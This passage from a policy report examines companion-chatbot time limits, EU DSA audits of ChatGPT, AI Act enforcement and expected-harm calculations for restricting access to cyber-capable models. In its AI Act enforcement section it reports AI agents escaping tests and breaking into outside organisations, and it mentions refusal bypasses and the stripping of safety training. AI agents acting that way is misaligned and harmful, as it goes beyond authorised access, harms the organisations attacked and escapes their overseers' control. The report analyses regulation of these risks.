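However, the rules have well-known loopholes. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* describes how minors can register for companion apps with an adult's identity number or phone number, even though China has a national identity system that the United States lacks. In July 2026, the privacy policy of Maoxiang, a companion app from ByteDance, stated that the company "may" verify ages. Users could switch on the minor mode by admitting they were under age, but few teenagers who want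 the full service will do that.

Sofi hoped that China's rule would be a large natural experiment on whether interruptions reduce overuse, but the experiment has been messy. Doubao and Qwen, the country's two largest AI apps, with about 345 million and 166 million monthly users, shut down their user-built characters around the day the rule took effect. Tencent's Yuanbao had done so two weeks earlier. Smaller apps kept running, and some users may have moved to them. If companion use falls, it will be hard to tell whether the reminders or the loss of the characters caused it.

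Reminders are probably less effective than hard time limits, because a reminder relies on the judgement of someone who has already talked for two or three hours. Reminders may still help a person who has lost track of time.

### People with nobody else to talk to

Reminders could also do harm. An isolated person may be confiding in a chatbot when a notice appears saying it is not human, and may take this as a rebuke for having nobody better to tell. Fang and colleagues mention earlier research in which people who saw their chatbot as more humanlike tended to be less lonely. If that impression helps reduce loneliness, a notice designed to break it could remove some of the benefit. However, this evidence is also correlational, and most users presumably already know that they are talking to software.

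The objection applies most strongly to New York. The New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025) requires a notice only that users are not communicating with a human, and the notice need not suggest a break or anyone else to talk to. China's two-hour message concerns time, so it can be a mild reminder of how long the user has been chatting. A ceiling is more dangerous because a session might end while a teenager is talking about suicide. Adam's Law requires a crisis protocol as well as the ceilings, and a sensible company would let the protocol override the timer.

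A public-health approach would regulate the product instead of interrupting the user. Regulators would collect reports of harm, as they do for medicines, and order companies to repair or withdraw dangerous chatbots, as they do with faulty toys. An isolated person could then talk for as long as they liked to a chatbot that met the standard. Some laws already contain parts of this approach. Adam's Law requires companies to accept incident reports from outsiders and requires the state's attorney general to open a complaints channel by 2028. In October 2026, New York passed a second law on companion chatbots, which bans a dozen "unsafe" features for minors, such as claims to have emotions. Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026) reports that the penalties could include shutting the chatbot down.

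A recall is the better remedy where a chatbot encourages self-harm, because even an hour with such a product is too much. It works less well against dependence, which may come from a product working as its makers intended. A recall can also hurt isolated people more than any reminder would. When Doubao and Qwen closed their custom characters, users got ten days' notice. Just Security describes people mourning characters modelled on dead relatives, and others losing what they regarded as a partner of two years, but some parents of young children were relieved. A regulator that withdraws a companion chatbot should at least give users more notice than that.

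### Adding up one person's hours

No record follows a chatbot user between companies the way a dose record follows a radiation worker between employers. Under Adam's Law, each company can count only the time on its own service, so a teenager with three companion apps could talk for six hours a day without exceeding any company's limit. The CHATBOT Act has the same gap, since a parent's limit would cover only one company's chatbot. A second account or a borrowed phone makes the count even less reliable.

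Companies need to know more about their users to measure chatbot use in more useful ways. Sofi points out that a reminder after two hours needs only a timer, and that nobody has to read the messages. A daily total requires an account that links a user's sessions. A limit for children requires the company to find out which users are children, and a total across companies requires all of them to recognise the same person.

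Companies could in principle report each child's hours of chatbot use to a central register under the child's name. The register would show, for example, that a 15-year-old was awake at three in the morning and which companion chatbot the child was confiding in. A leak would be harmful even if it included none of the conversations.

Age checks affect adults too. Adam's Law lets a company skip them if it treats every user as a child, but then it cannot lift the limits for anyone unless it actually knows the person is an adult. Few companies will want to cut off paying adults after an hour, so most will probably check. The GUARD Act would accept a government identity document, or information that a bank, an app store or the maker of a device's operating system already holds. Senator Alex Padilla voted for the bill but raised concerns about data security, and a software industry group opposed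 it partly because companies would collect identity documents.

The CHATBOT Act would not require age checks. Companies would have duties only toward users they know, or should know from the circumstances, are minors. Teenagers would lose privacy, however, because a parent with a family account could read the full record of every conversation. This might save a child in danger, but it could also stop a child from speaking up about a problem with the parent. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, objects on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the bill imposes a single way of raising children.

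Using the phone to track a person's total time with chatbots is probably the least intrusive way to measure it. Phones already record the time spent in each app, and could add up the time spent in chatbot apps without sending the total to anyone. A separate California law requires apps to ask the operating system or app store for the user's age range, so an app can learn that someone is under 18 without seeing an identity document. The phone's total would still leave out conversations on a school laptop, and might not reliably separate time with a companion from time with a homework helper in the same app.

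A total kept only on the phone is also hard to audit. An auditor could compare company logs with the phones of volunteer families, but a teenager secretly using a second account is unlikely to be in one of those families.

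## European audit duties triggered by the number of users

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), an online service with enough users must assess its risks and pay for an independent audit every year. The threshold is based on the number of users rather than hours of use. It triggers these duties but does not limit exposure, because the service may keep growing whatever the auditor finds. Lawmakers wrote the DSA with social networks, marketplaces and search engines in mind, and in August 2026 the European Commission extended the act's strictest duties to ChatGPT.

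### From a user count to an audit

The law works in five steps:

1. The company publishes the average number of people in the EU who use its service each month. It must update the figure at least every six months, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains.
2. If the figure is 45 million or more, about a tenth of the EU's population, the Commission can designate the service as "very large".
3. Four months later, extra duties begin. Each year the company must assess the "systemic risks" of its service, such as illegal content, harm to children or to users' mental health, and interference with elections. It must then reduce them.
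4. Once a year the company hires an outside auditor, at its own expense, to check whether it has complied.
5. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the auditor recommends changes. The company has a month to adopt them or explain in writing why it will not.

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that DSA fines totaled €870 million by the end of August 2026, of which the marketplace AliExpress owed €550 million. The Commission can withdraw a designation if a service stays below 45 million users for a year.

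The number of users is a crude measure of exposure, because someone who visits once a month counts the same as someone who stays for three hours a day, but it is fairly easy to audit. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the audits of 23 services and reports that auditors gave 91% of the services a positive opinion on their published user numbers. KPMG is itself one of the auditors. The audits begin only after designation, so no DSA auditor checks the count of a service that reports 44 million users.

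### Whether ChatGPT is a search engine

OpenAI publishes a user count only for ChatGPT's search function. The first two figures below come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, and the third comes from Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*. The fourth comes from Search Engine Journal, and the latest from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

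| Period ending | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The user count rose from just below the threshold in one report to more than two and a half times the threshold in the next. The Commission then took ten months to designate the service, mainly because it was unclear whether the law covered chatbots.

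Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) explains that the Digital Services Act (DSA) defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. A chatbot that answers only from its training doesn't do that, but ChatGPT can now search the web. On 31 August 2026 the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine, making it the first chatbot designated under the DSA. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties.

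It is still unclear how much of ChatGPT those duties cover. Most people use it to chat, often without any web search, and the designation does not appear to separate the two functions. The Commission's designation of Snapchat covered the social network but not private messaging. Vermeulen and Lemoine think chat is arguably a "related system" of the search engine, which would require OpenAI to assess its risks too. A teenager who confides in ChatGPT about loneliness probably triggers no web search, so a narrow reading could leave out the conversations that worry parents most.

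A companion chatbot that never searches the web would not count as a search engine, however many users it had, though it might count as an online platform if its users publish characters for others to talk to. As with the steering wheel in a robotaxi, the feature that brings a product under the rule isn't the main source of its risk. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* predicts that other assistants with web search will also face the question of whether they are search engines. The Commission may also revisit the law's scope. It opened an evaluation of the DSA on 4 December 2026, which includes the range of services covered, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes*. The Commission aims to finish by November 2027.

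### What the audits have found

Auditors give each duty, and the service as a whole, one of three opinions: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". They may also decline to reach a conclusion.

In the 2025 round, 19 of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion, although only 6% of the opinions on individual duties were negative, with 79% positive and 15% positive with comments. Both results are possible because failing one duty is normally enough to fail the whole service. For example, a service with 40 duties and an independent 6% chance of failing each one would have about an 8% chance (0.94⁴⁰) of passing them all.

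An overall "negative" audit opinion is a poor measure of how dangerous a service is. The most common failure was not promptly and fully telling people who had reported illegal content what the company had decided and how they could challenge it. Auditors gave 43% of services a negative opinion on this requirement.

Auditors were less certain about the duties that matter most for safety. On the duty to reduce systemic risks, they gave 30% of services a positive opinion, 43% a positive opinion with comments and 9% a negative opinion. They reached no conclusion on 17%, mostly social networks that the Commission was already investigating.

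Even a positive opinion on that duty may mean only that the company's documentation is complete. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reviewed the first 19 audits and found that auditors mostly checked whether a company had a documented process and had linked each risk to a measure against it. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) adds that companies had defined some of the benchmarks themselves, much as providers choose their own test targets under Article 9 of the AI Act.

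Some findings do concern actual harm. Pornhub has refused to check every visitor's age, arguing that checks would drive people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected that argument and in 2026 rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, as Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. The risk assessments have also begun to cover chatbots. The risks listed in Google's latest assessments include unhealthy relationships with chatbots and the use of AI by people thinking about suicide.

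### Who chooses the auditor

The audited company chooses and pays its auditor. Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. According to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*, many of the auditors already had business relationships with the platforms.

The DSA has some safeguards against this conflict of interest. The fee must not depend on the result, the auditor must not have sold the company related services in the previous year, and no firm may audit the same service for more than ten years in a row. But the auditor still needs the company's goodwill to get next year's contract.

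The social network X shows how weak the safeguards can be. FTI also did X's first audit, and was the only auditor in that round to give a negative opinion on systemic risk. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, advertising and content moderation contributed to systemic risks. X refused to follow FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's open investigation, and then replaced FTI with BDO.

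BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold their opinion on any duty the Commission is investigating, because the Commission may have evidence they haven't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. The public therefore gets no audit opinion on the duties where the Commission already suspects a violation. Auditors also disagree on how to handle the overall opinion in such cases. By KPMG's count, X failed no individual duty in 2025 but received a negative overall opinion because of the investigations, while Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion for the same reason.

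Paid auditors do sometimes criticise their clients. FTI has twice given Pornhub a failing audit, and among the 19 services that had published two rounds of audits by late 2025, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors. Changing auditors can be healthy, and some other EU audit rules require it. The problem is that the company decides when to change. The Commission already charges designated companies a yearly fee for supervision, so it could collect the cost of the audits the same way and choose the auditors itself. Researchers have tested a similar arrangement experimentally in other industries.

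### The AI Act's numbers

The DSA applies to services, such as ChatGPT. The AI Act has separate numbers for the general-purpose models behind them.

| Number | What it counts | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 45 million (DSA) | Monthly EU users of a service | Yearly risk assessment and independent audit, once designated |
| 10²⁵ operations (AI Act) | Computation used to train a model | Presumption of systemic risk, with extra safety duties |
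| 10,000 (AI Act, Annex XIII) | Registered business users of a model in the EU | Presumption that the model's reach has a high impact on the EU market |

A developer whose model passes 10²⁵ operations must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. Annex XIII lists the factors it should consider, including the model's size, training data, abilities and reach. Having 10,000 business users establishes only a model's reach, so it doesn't by itself put the model in the systemic-risk category.

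The threshold for business users is also an odd measure of reach, since 10,000 freelancers would meet it but 500 banks with millions of customers each would not. The annex requires the Commission to consider the number of registered end-users as well, but sets no threshold for them. Both counts may miss use of open-weight models.

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. For a model with systemic risk, the developer must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Act does not require a yearly independent audit. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, described testing by outside experts as an obligation for very capable models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But the Act does not specify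 who must run the tests, and the detailed expectations about outside testers come from a voluntary code of practice.

In an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, three advocacy groups ask the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers declare about themselves, including their computation figures.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. Its AI Office can now demand documents, test models itself and order corrections. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In serious cases, the office can also restrict a model's availability in the EU.

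The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, a Commission spokesman said (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Some questions concerned safety, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release, and others concerned copyright and training data. It is unclear how many companies had to answer the safety questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says the more than 30 companies had not published a proper summary of their training data, and treats the safety questions as a separate set for developers the Commission hasn't named.

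In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions, asking how many such incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen told reporters that companies had been filing incident reports, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. An outside auditor who relied on the companies' records would also have missed those actions.

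Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The AI Act exempts some research, but the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. On 6 December, the Commission was still studying the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

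### Growth without a ceiling

Under both laws, reach helps determine who receives more scrutiny, but neither law lets the Commission cap the number of users. The strongest measures are all-or-nothing. The Commission can take a model off the EU market, and in extreme cases a court can temporarily block a service.

The main argument for auditing large services rather than capping their users is that a service's size doesn't show that it has faults. Size does justify looking harder for them, because a fault in a large service can hurt more people. The break-ins of summer 2026 happened in tests, so a cap on the number of customers would not have prevented them. A cap could also push people from an audited service to a smaller one that nobody audits, which is essentially Pornhub's argument against age checks.

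Capping only the services that fail their audits would not work either. A regulator who set user limits from the 2025 audit opinions would have restricted Wikipedia and let Stripchat, a pornographic webcam site, grow. In KPMG's comparison, Wikipedia had the highest share of negative opinions, and Stripchat was the only service with a fully positive opinion. Wikipedia's share may be inflated, because its auditor gave one verdict for each article of the law and KPMG applied that verdict to every duty in the article.

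The argument against the present approach is that a service can grow for years while its problems remain unresolved. Pornhub has twice failed on protecting minors without having to turn any users away. The number of EU users of ChatGPT's search function grew by 54% between the first count above the threshold and the latest one, before any DSA audit. OpenAI would have had to cut the harm per user by 35% to keep total harm constant.

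The first 19 services to be designated published their first audits about 19 months later. On the same schedule, ChatGPT's first audit would appear around the end of March 2028, nearly two and a half years after its user count passed 45 million.

A possible compromise is to stop a service from adding users while a serious finding remains open. The Commission would have to confirm the finding first, so that a minor lapse, such as a late email, could not trigger a freeze. The freeze would give companies a strong reason to fix problems quickly, and it would require audits that measure harm to users, which most DSA audits don't yet do. But it would protect only people who had not yet joined, and not, for example, a teenager who already spent hours a day on the service.

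## Limiting who can use a dangerous model: expected harm and access

Limiting the number of users does not account for who they are, which matters more when a model can break into computer networks. Developers and governments have therefore begun to give access to such models only to people and organisations they have vetted. Vetted access is one *release condition*, or way of making a model available; others include public access over the internet and open weights. Researchers have tried to calculate how strict the release condition must be, starting from the amount of harm that society would accept.

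### From acceptable harm to a limit on capability

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, set out the approach in 2024. A *risk threshold* is a limit on added risk. To use invented numbers, the limit might be a rise of one percentage point in the yearly chance of a $1 billion cyberattack. The company then maps how a model could cause such an attack and estimates the level of capability at which the added risk would pass the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold.

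Koessler and colleagues wanted companies to rely mainly on the capability threshold for now, because testing what a model can do is more reliable than estimating harm. They also warned that companies would have a reason to produce low estimates of risk. If a company includes its competitors' models in the baseline risk, its own model seems to add little, and every company can justify being reckless by pointing to the others.

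Companies adopted capability thresholds but mostly left out the risk thresholds that were supposed to justify them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the published safety policies of 12 companies. No company expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. No company scored above 10% for setting measurable standards for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate at which users may get around the model's refusals. OpenAI and Anthropic kept the option of judging their safeguards by comparing them with what competitors do.

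Some companies have since revised their policies, but according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), capability thresholds still usually serve as a proxy for risk. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan contrast this with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, where government agencies commonly define acceptable risk and inspect companies for compliance.

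### Expected harm under different release conditions

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a common measure for the companies' differing thresholds. For cyberattacks, the measure is expected harm in dollars per year. For each type of attack, such as phishing (tricking people into giving up their passwords) or ransomware (locking a victim's files until the victim pays), the paper multiplies the number of attempts by the probability of success and the harm per success.

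The harm that AI adds is the difference it makes, summed over the routes:

added harm = sum over all routes of (harm with AI − harm without AI)

An *exposure scalar* then adjusts this sum for the release condition:

added harm under a release condition = exposure scalar × added harm under public access

Public access has a scalar of 1. Vetted access has a lower scalar because fewer attackers can reach the model. Open weights can have a higher scalar, which Anterola and colleagues set at 2, because anyone can copy the model, remove its safeguards and build it into automated tools.

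Their example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and offered only to selected partners. For phishing, they assume that criminals would make 80 million attempts a year without AI. Public access to the model would add 20% more attempts, or 16 million, of which 12% would succeed at a cost of $10,000 each:

16 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion a year

They repeat this for ten routes and group the results by the attacker's skill. The table shows the total of their figures for each group.

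| Type of attack, from least to most skilled | Added harm per year, public access | Exposure scalar, vetted access | Added harm per year, vetted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and simple malware | $26.4 billion | 0.001 | $26 million |
| Email fraud, and ransomware against small firms | $23.3 billion | 0.005 | $116 million |
| Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $18.0 billion | 0.009 | $162 million |
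| Attacks through unknown software flaws or suppliers | $0.24 billion | 0.045 | $11 million |
| Attacks on critical infrastructure or a whole country | $0.01 billion | 0.09 | $1 million |
| Total | $67.9 billion | | $316 million |

The scalar for vetted access is higher for more skilled actors because a foreign intelligence service can pose as a legitimate company, while a petty fraudster will rarely pass an identity check.

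To find the most exposure a regulator could allow, they divide the acceptable harm by the harm at full public access:

$1 billion ÷ $67.9 billion = 1.5%

$500 million ÷ $67.9 billion = 0.74%

A company that wanted to stay under $1 billion a year would therefore have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of public access. Exposure depends on who the users are, so this is not the same as admitting 1.5% of the public. A single ransomware gang could add a great deal of exposure, far more than thousands of honest security engineers, who would add almost none. On the assumptions in the table, vetted access would meet both targets, while public access with stronger safety filters would miss them by a wide margin, at $39.3 billion.

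The $1 billion benchmark comes from a California law, SB 53, which applies it to the damage from a single incident. Anterola and colleagues apply it to a whole year of mostly small crimes, and acknowledge that this is a different quantity. They estimate that cybercrime already causes $500 billion in losses worldwide each year, so the limit is very strict: an extra $1 billion would be a rise of 0.2%, too small to detect in crime statistics. A regulator could not check compliance by counting the harm, so it would have to audit the company's controls.

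### How much the numbers can bear

The $500 billion figure has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and every result scales with it. At the bottom of that range, public access would add $13.6 billion of harm, and the company could allow 7.4% of public exposure under the $1 billion benchmark. At the top, public access would add $135.8 billion, and the company could allow 0.74%.

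Anterola and colleagues chose most of the other inputs as illustrations. They picked the attempts, success rates and losses for the ten routes so that the harm without AI would add up to $500 billion. They did not base the exposure scalars on measurements, and they describe the 1.5% and 0.74% as targets for an audit, not as evidence that any company meets them. They firmly defend only the claim that harm from public access would exceed $1 billion a year anywhere in the confidence interval.

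That claim holds even if the inputs change quite a lot. For attacks on large companies, they use a 60% success rate because Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts. Their alternative method, which multiplies estimates for each stage of an attack, gives 8.4%. Using that rate would reduce the total from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion. They also leave out the help that AI gives to defenders. If that help prevented three quarters of the added harm from the two least skilled groups, the total would be $30.7 billion.

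They call the total an upper bound because of this omission, but another omission lowers the total. The phishing sum counts only the additional attempts. If existing phishers also used the model, and their success rate rose from 10% to 12%, phishing alone would add $35.2 billion instead of $19.2 billion.

A more serious weakness is that the estimate hardly distinguishes a dangerous model from an ordinary one. By the paper's calculation, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion a year in expected harm, so it would be limited to 2% of public exposure. A weaker model would presumably also help phishers less, but the phishing part of the estimate doesn't use any test results. Taken literally, the formula would have restricted public access to earlier models almost as strictly as to Mythos Preview.

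Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a minimum standard, or "floor", triggered by a model's capability rather than by the dollar figure. Every company would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model can complete the whole simulated attack within a fixed computing budget. The first models to do so were Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts. The floor would have applied to both companies. OpenAI's own policy called for extra safeguards at that point, while Anthropic's had no cyber threshold, although the company restricted its model anyway.

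The rule needs one repair, because a single lucky success can still trigger it. The requirement that the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate be above zero is meant to prevent this, but with the specified kind of interval, one success is enough to meet it, however many attempts the testers make. The chance of triggering the rule therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of triggering it in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50.

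### Why the method gives no number for biological weapons

The same formula could give the expected deaths from biological attacks, but Anterola and colleagues decline to put numbers in it. Criminals attempt cybercrime millions of times a year, so researchers can check an estimate against complaints, surveys and insurance claims. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed the success rate, and the death toll is hypothetical. Experts can still give estimates, but there are no records to check them against.

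Tests of AI models do not fill the gap. An attacker would have to succeed at a series of stages, from planning through production to release, and the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Models already help a lot with information, but the later stages depend on materials and practical laboratory skill. A large improvement in planning barely raises the overall chance if a later stage almost always fails. That protection may not last, since laboratory automation is making some of the practical work easier, and an attacker may have more than one way to complete a stage.

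The closest thing to a test of the whole process is a set of trials in which Anthropic compared plans that people wrote with and without a model's help. Claude Opus 4 multiplied their scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just under the warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small, and Anthropic published no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the later fall could be due to chance.

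Anterola and colleagues suggest that a future floor could apply when a model doubles the chance of a successful attack, mainly by helping with the practical stages. A ratio doesn't require counting attacks, but it can't produce an exposure limit, because a regulator deciding how many people could have access would need to know whether the chance had doubled from one in a billion or from one in a hundred.

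### Auditing a claim of restricted access

Anterola and colleagues call their cyber floor "verifiable now but not yet enforceable". An outside laboratory with access to a model can run the simulated attack and see whether it succeeds. Checking who else can use the model is harder, because the evidence sits inside the company. They break the exposure scalar for each type of attacker into five parts:

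exposure = access × capability kept × throughput × share undetected + leakage

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of ransomware gangs get past a company's identity checks. The model works at full strength for them, usage limits halve the number of attacks they can run, and monitoring misses 20% of their activity. Stolen accounts and similar leaks add 0.5 percentage points of exposure. Total exposure is 0.10 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.005 = 0.015, which is exactly the 1.5% target. Leakage is a separate term in the sum, so better identity checks do not reduce it. If leakage were 2%, the company would miss the target even if it turned away every gang that applied.

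| Control | What an auditor would need to find out |
|---|---|
| Identity checks | How often the company approves a false identity, or a front company buying for someone else |
| Refusals | How often testers can talk the model into helping with an attack |
| Monitoring | How much deliberate misuse by testers goes unnoticed |
| Account security | How often outsiders take over an approved account |
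| Security of the weights | Whether an insider or intruder could copy the model itself |

Unauthorized access to Mythos Preview shows why leakage needs its own audit. Business Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos breached! Unauthorised access raises security concerns* reports that Anthropic had restricted the model to 40 companies. On the day of the announcement, members of a private Discord channel gained access using the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. An audit of only the 40 approved companies would have missed this. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group used the model for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, and that Anthropic had found no sign of a breach of its own systems.

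Monitoring can also reduce legitimate users' privacy. OpenAI runs a vetted programme for GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests than OpenAI's general models. The News International's *OpenAI unveils restricted cybersecurity AI model after Anthropic Mythos* reports that users in the higher tiers may have to give up "zero data retention", which means OpenAI keeps no record of their requests. A security firm investigating an unrepaired flaw in a bank's software would then have to trust OpenAI with the details.

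The floor is not yet enforceable because no official body can demand this evidence from every company and penalise those that fall short. California's SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own published policy, so it cannot enforce a standard the developer never adopted.

### The cost to defenders

People who repair software need the same abilities as those who attack it. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that restricting a model to a small group reduces misuse but leaves most defenders dependent on the developer's private choice of partners. It favours programmes like OpenAI's, which grew to include thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams.

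Governments can also restrict who uses a model. The US government blocked access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 on national security grounds and then authorised limited access in late June 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Authorizes Limited Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). Security leaders objected that such limits put defenders at a disadvantage, as iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports.

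The objection is valid because the expected-harm formula counts the harm a new user might do but not the harm that user might prevent. Giving a hospital's security team access adds a little exposure, since someone could steal its account, but the team may also use the model to stop a ransomware attack. A regulator who enforced only the 1.5% target would have no reason to give the team access.

### Where harm does not follow exposure

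The exposure scalar rests on the assumption that cutting exposure by 98.5% cuts harm by 98.5%. This is plausible for frequent crimes. Phishing, for example, consists of millions of small frauds, so if 98.5% of the people who would use a model for phishing cannot access it, about 98.5% of the frauds it would have added should disappear. Even then, some of the people blocked will switch to another model.

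The assumption is much weaker where any one of many users could cause the same disaster. Suppose public access would let 1,000 malicious people try to shut down a national power grid, each with a 1% chance of success. At least one of them is almost certain to succeed. If vetting keeps out all but 15, the chance that someone succeeds falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 14%. Vetting therefore cuts exposure by 98.5% but the risk of a shutdown by only 86%.

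Vetting is also less effective against skilled attackers. In the table of attacks above, the most skilled attackers keep 9% of their exposure, 90 times as much as petty fraudsters. Vetted access seems to work well in that table because Anterola and colleagues assume that skilled attackers would cause very little of the added harm. If skilled attackers caused all $67.9 billion of it, vetted access would leave $6.1 billion a year, six times the benchmark.

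Theft of the weights can also undo the restriction in a single event. Suppose a model has a 1% chance per year of being stolen and published, and publication would raise its exposure scalar to 2, the value for open weights. That risk alone adds 0.01 × 2 = 2% to its expected exposure in the first year, which exceeds the 1.5% target. The loss would also be permanent, because nobody can recall the copies.

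Adding up expected harm can also hide a catastrophe. One of the ten routes is an attack on a whole country that would cause $10 billion in harm. Under the assumptions, the attack has a chance of about 1 in 4,200 per year, so it contributes $2.4 million to a total of $67.9 billion and appears in the original calculation as $0.00 billion. Even if it were 100 times as likely, it would make up less than 1% of the total.

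Regulators in other industries deal with this by setting stricter limits for larger accidents. Koessler and colleagues describe a Dutch rule for nuclear plants that makes the acceptable probability fall with the square of the number of deaths. The yearly probability may be at most 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people, 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths, and 1 in a billion for 1,000 deaths. A similar rule for AI would give the largest attacks their own limit, so they would not be obscured by a total made up mostly of phishing. It would also require someone to estimate the probability of very rare events, the same problem that left biological weapons without a number.

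### Tiers of access

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, published in autumn 2026, Toh and Jain sort AI systems into three tiers without estimating harm in dollars.

| Tier | Intended use | Who may use it | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Education and basic AI skills | Anyone, anonymously | Open |
| Exploration | Research and development | Registered users, with stricter checks for more capable systems | Open or restricted |
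| Frontier | The most capable systems and the most consequential work | Vetted organisations, with full records of use | Not available for download |

An official body, such as a national AI safety institute, would assign each system to a tier based on its capability, autonomy, field of application, intended use and safety record. The system would go into the highest tier that any of these factors indicates, so a homework tutor built on a frontier model would be in the frontier tier even though its users are children.

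This handles rare catastrophes better than a sum does, because low scores on three criteria cannot offset a high score on the fourth. But it may restrict too much. An agent that works for long periods with authority to act on its user's behalf would normally be pushed towards the frontier tier, even if it only orders groceries and answers email.

Toh and Jain also write the rule as a formula. It rates the breadth of access from 0 for nobody to 1 for anonymous downloads, and sets a limit that falls as a system becomes more capable. They give no values for the limit, so an auditor could check whether a company had kept records of its frontier users but not whether it had too many of them. Anterola and colleagues do supply numbers, but nobody has measured them. A regulator could start with Toh and Jain's tiers, which are ordered by strictness, and use audits of identity checks and account security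 to find out how much exposure each tier allows.

The case for keeping the frontier tier closed is that a developer can monitor, update or withdraw a model it hosts, but not one that people have downloaded. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from an open-weight Meta model for less than $200. A safety test of the original model therefore reveals little about the versions people make from it.

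They accept that closed tiers concentrate powerful technology in fewer hands, and that some developers will publish their weights regardless. Once someone publishes a model of similar ability, restricting the first one no longer does much to limit total exposure. But the restriction may have given defenders several months to repair the flaws that such models can find, provided that enough of them had access during that time.

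## Limits on what automated traders and AI agents may commit

Even a vetted user can lose a lot of money by letting software act unsupervised. Since before the current AI models existed, financial regulators have required brokers and trading firms to cap what their programs can buy and sell, and to check each order against the cap before sending it. Researchers have begun to design similar caps for AI agents, which now order goods, move money and trade shares for their users.

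### The American market access rule

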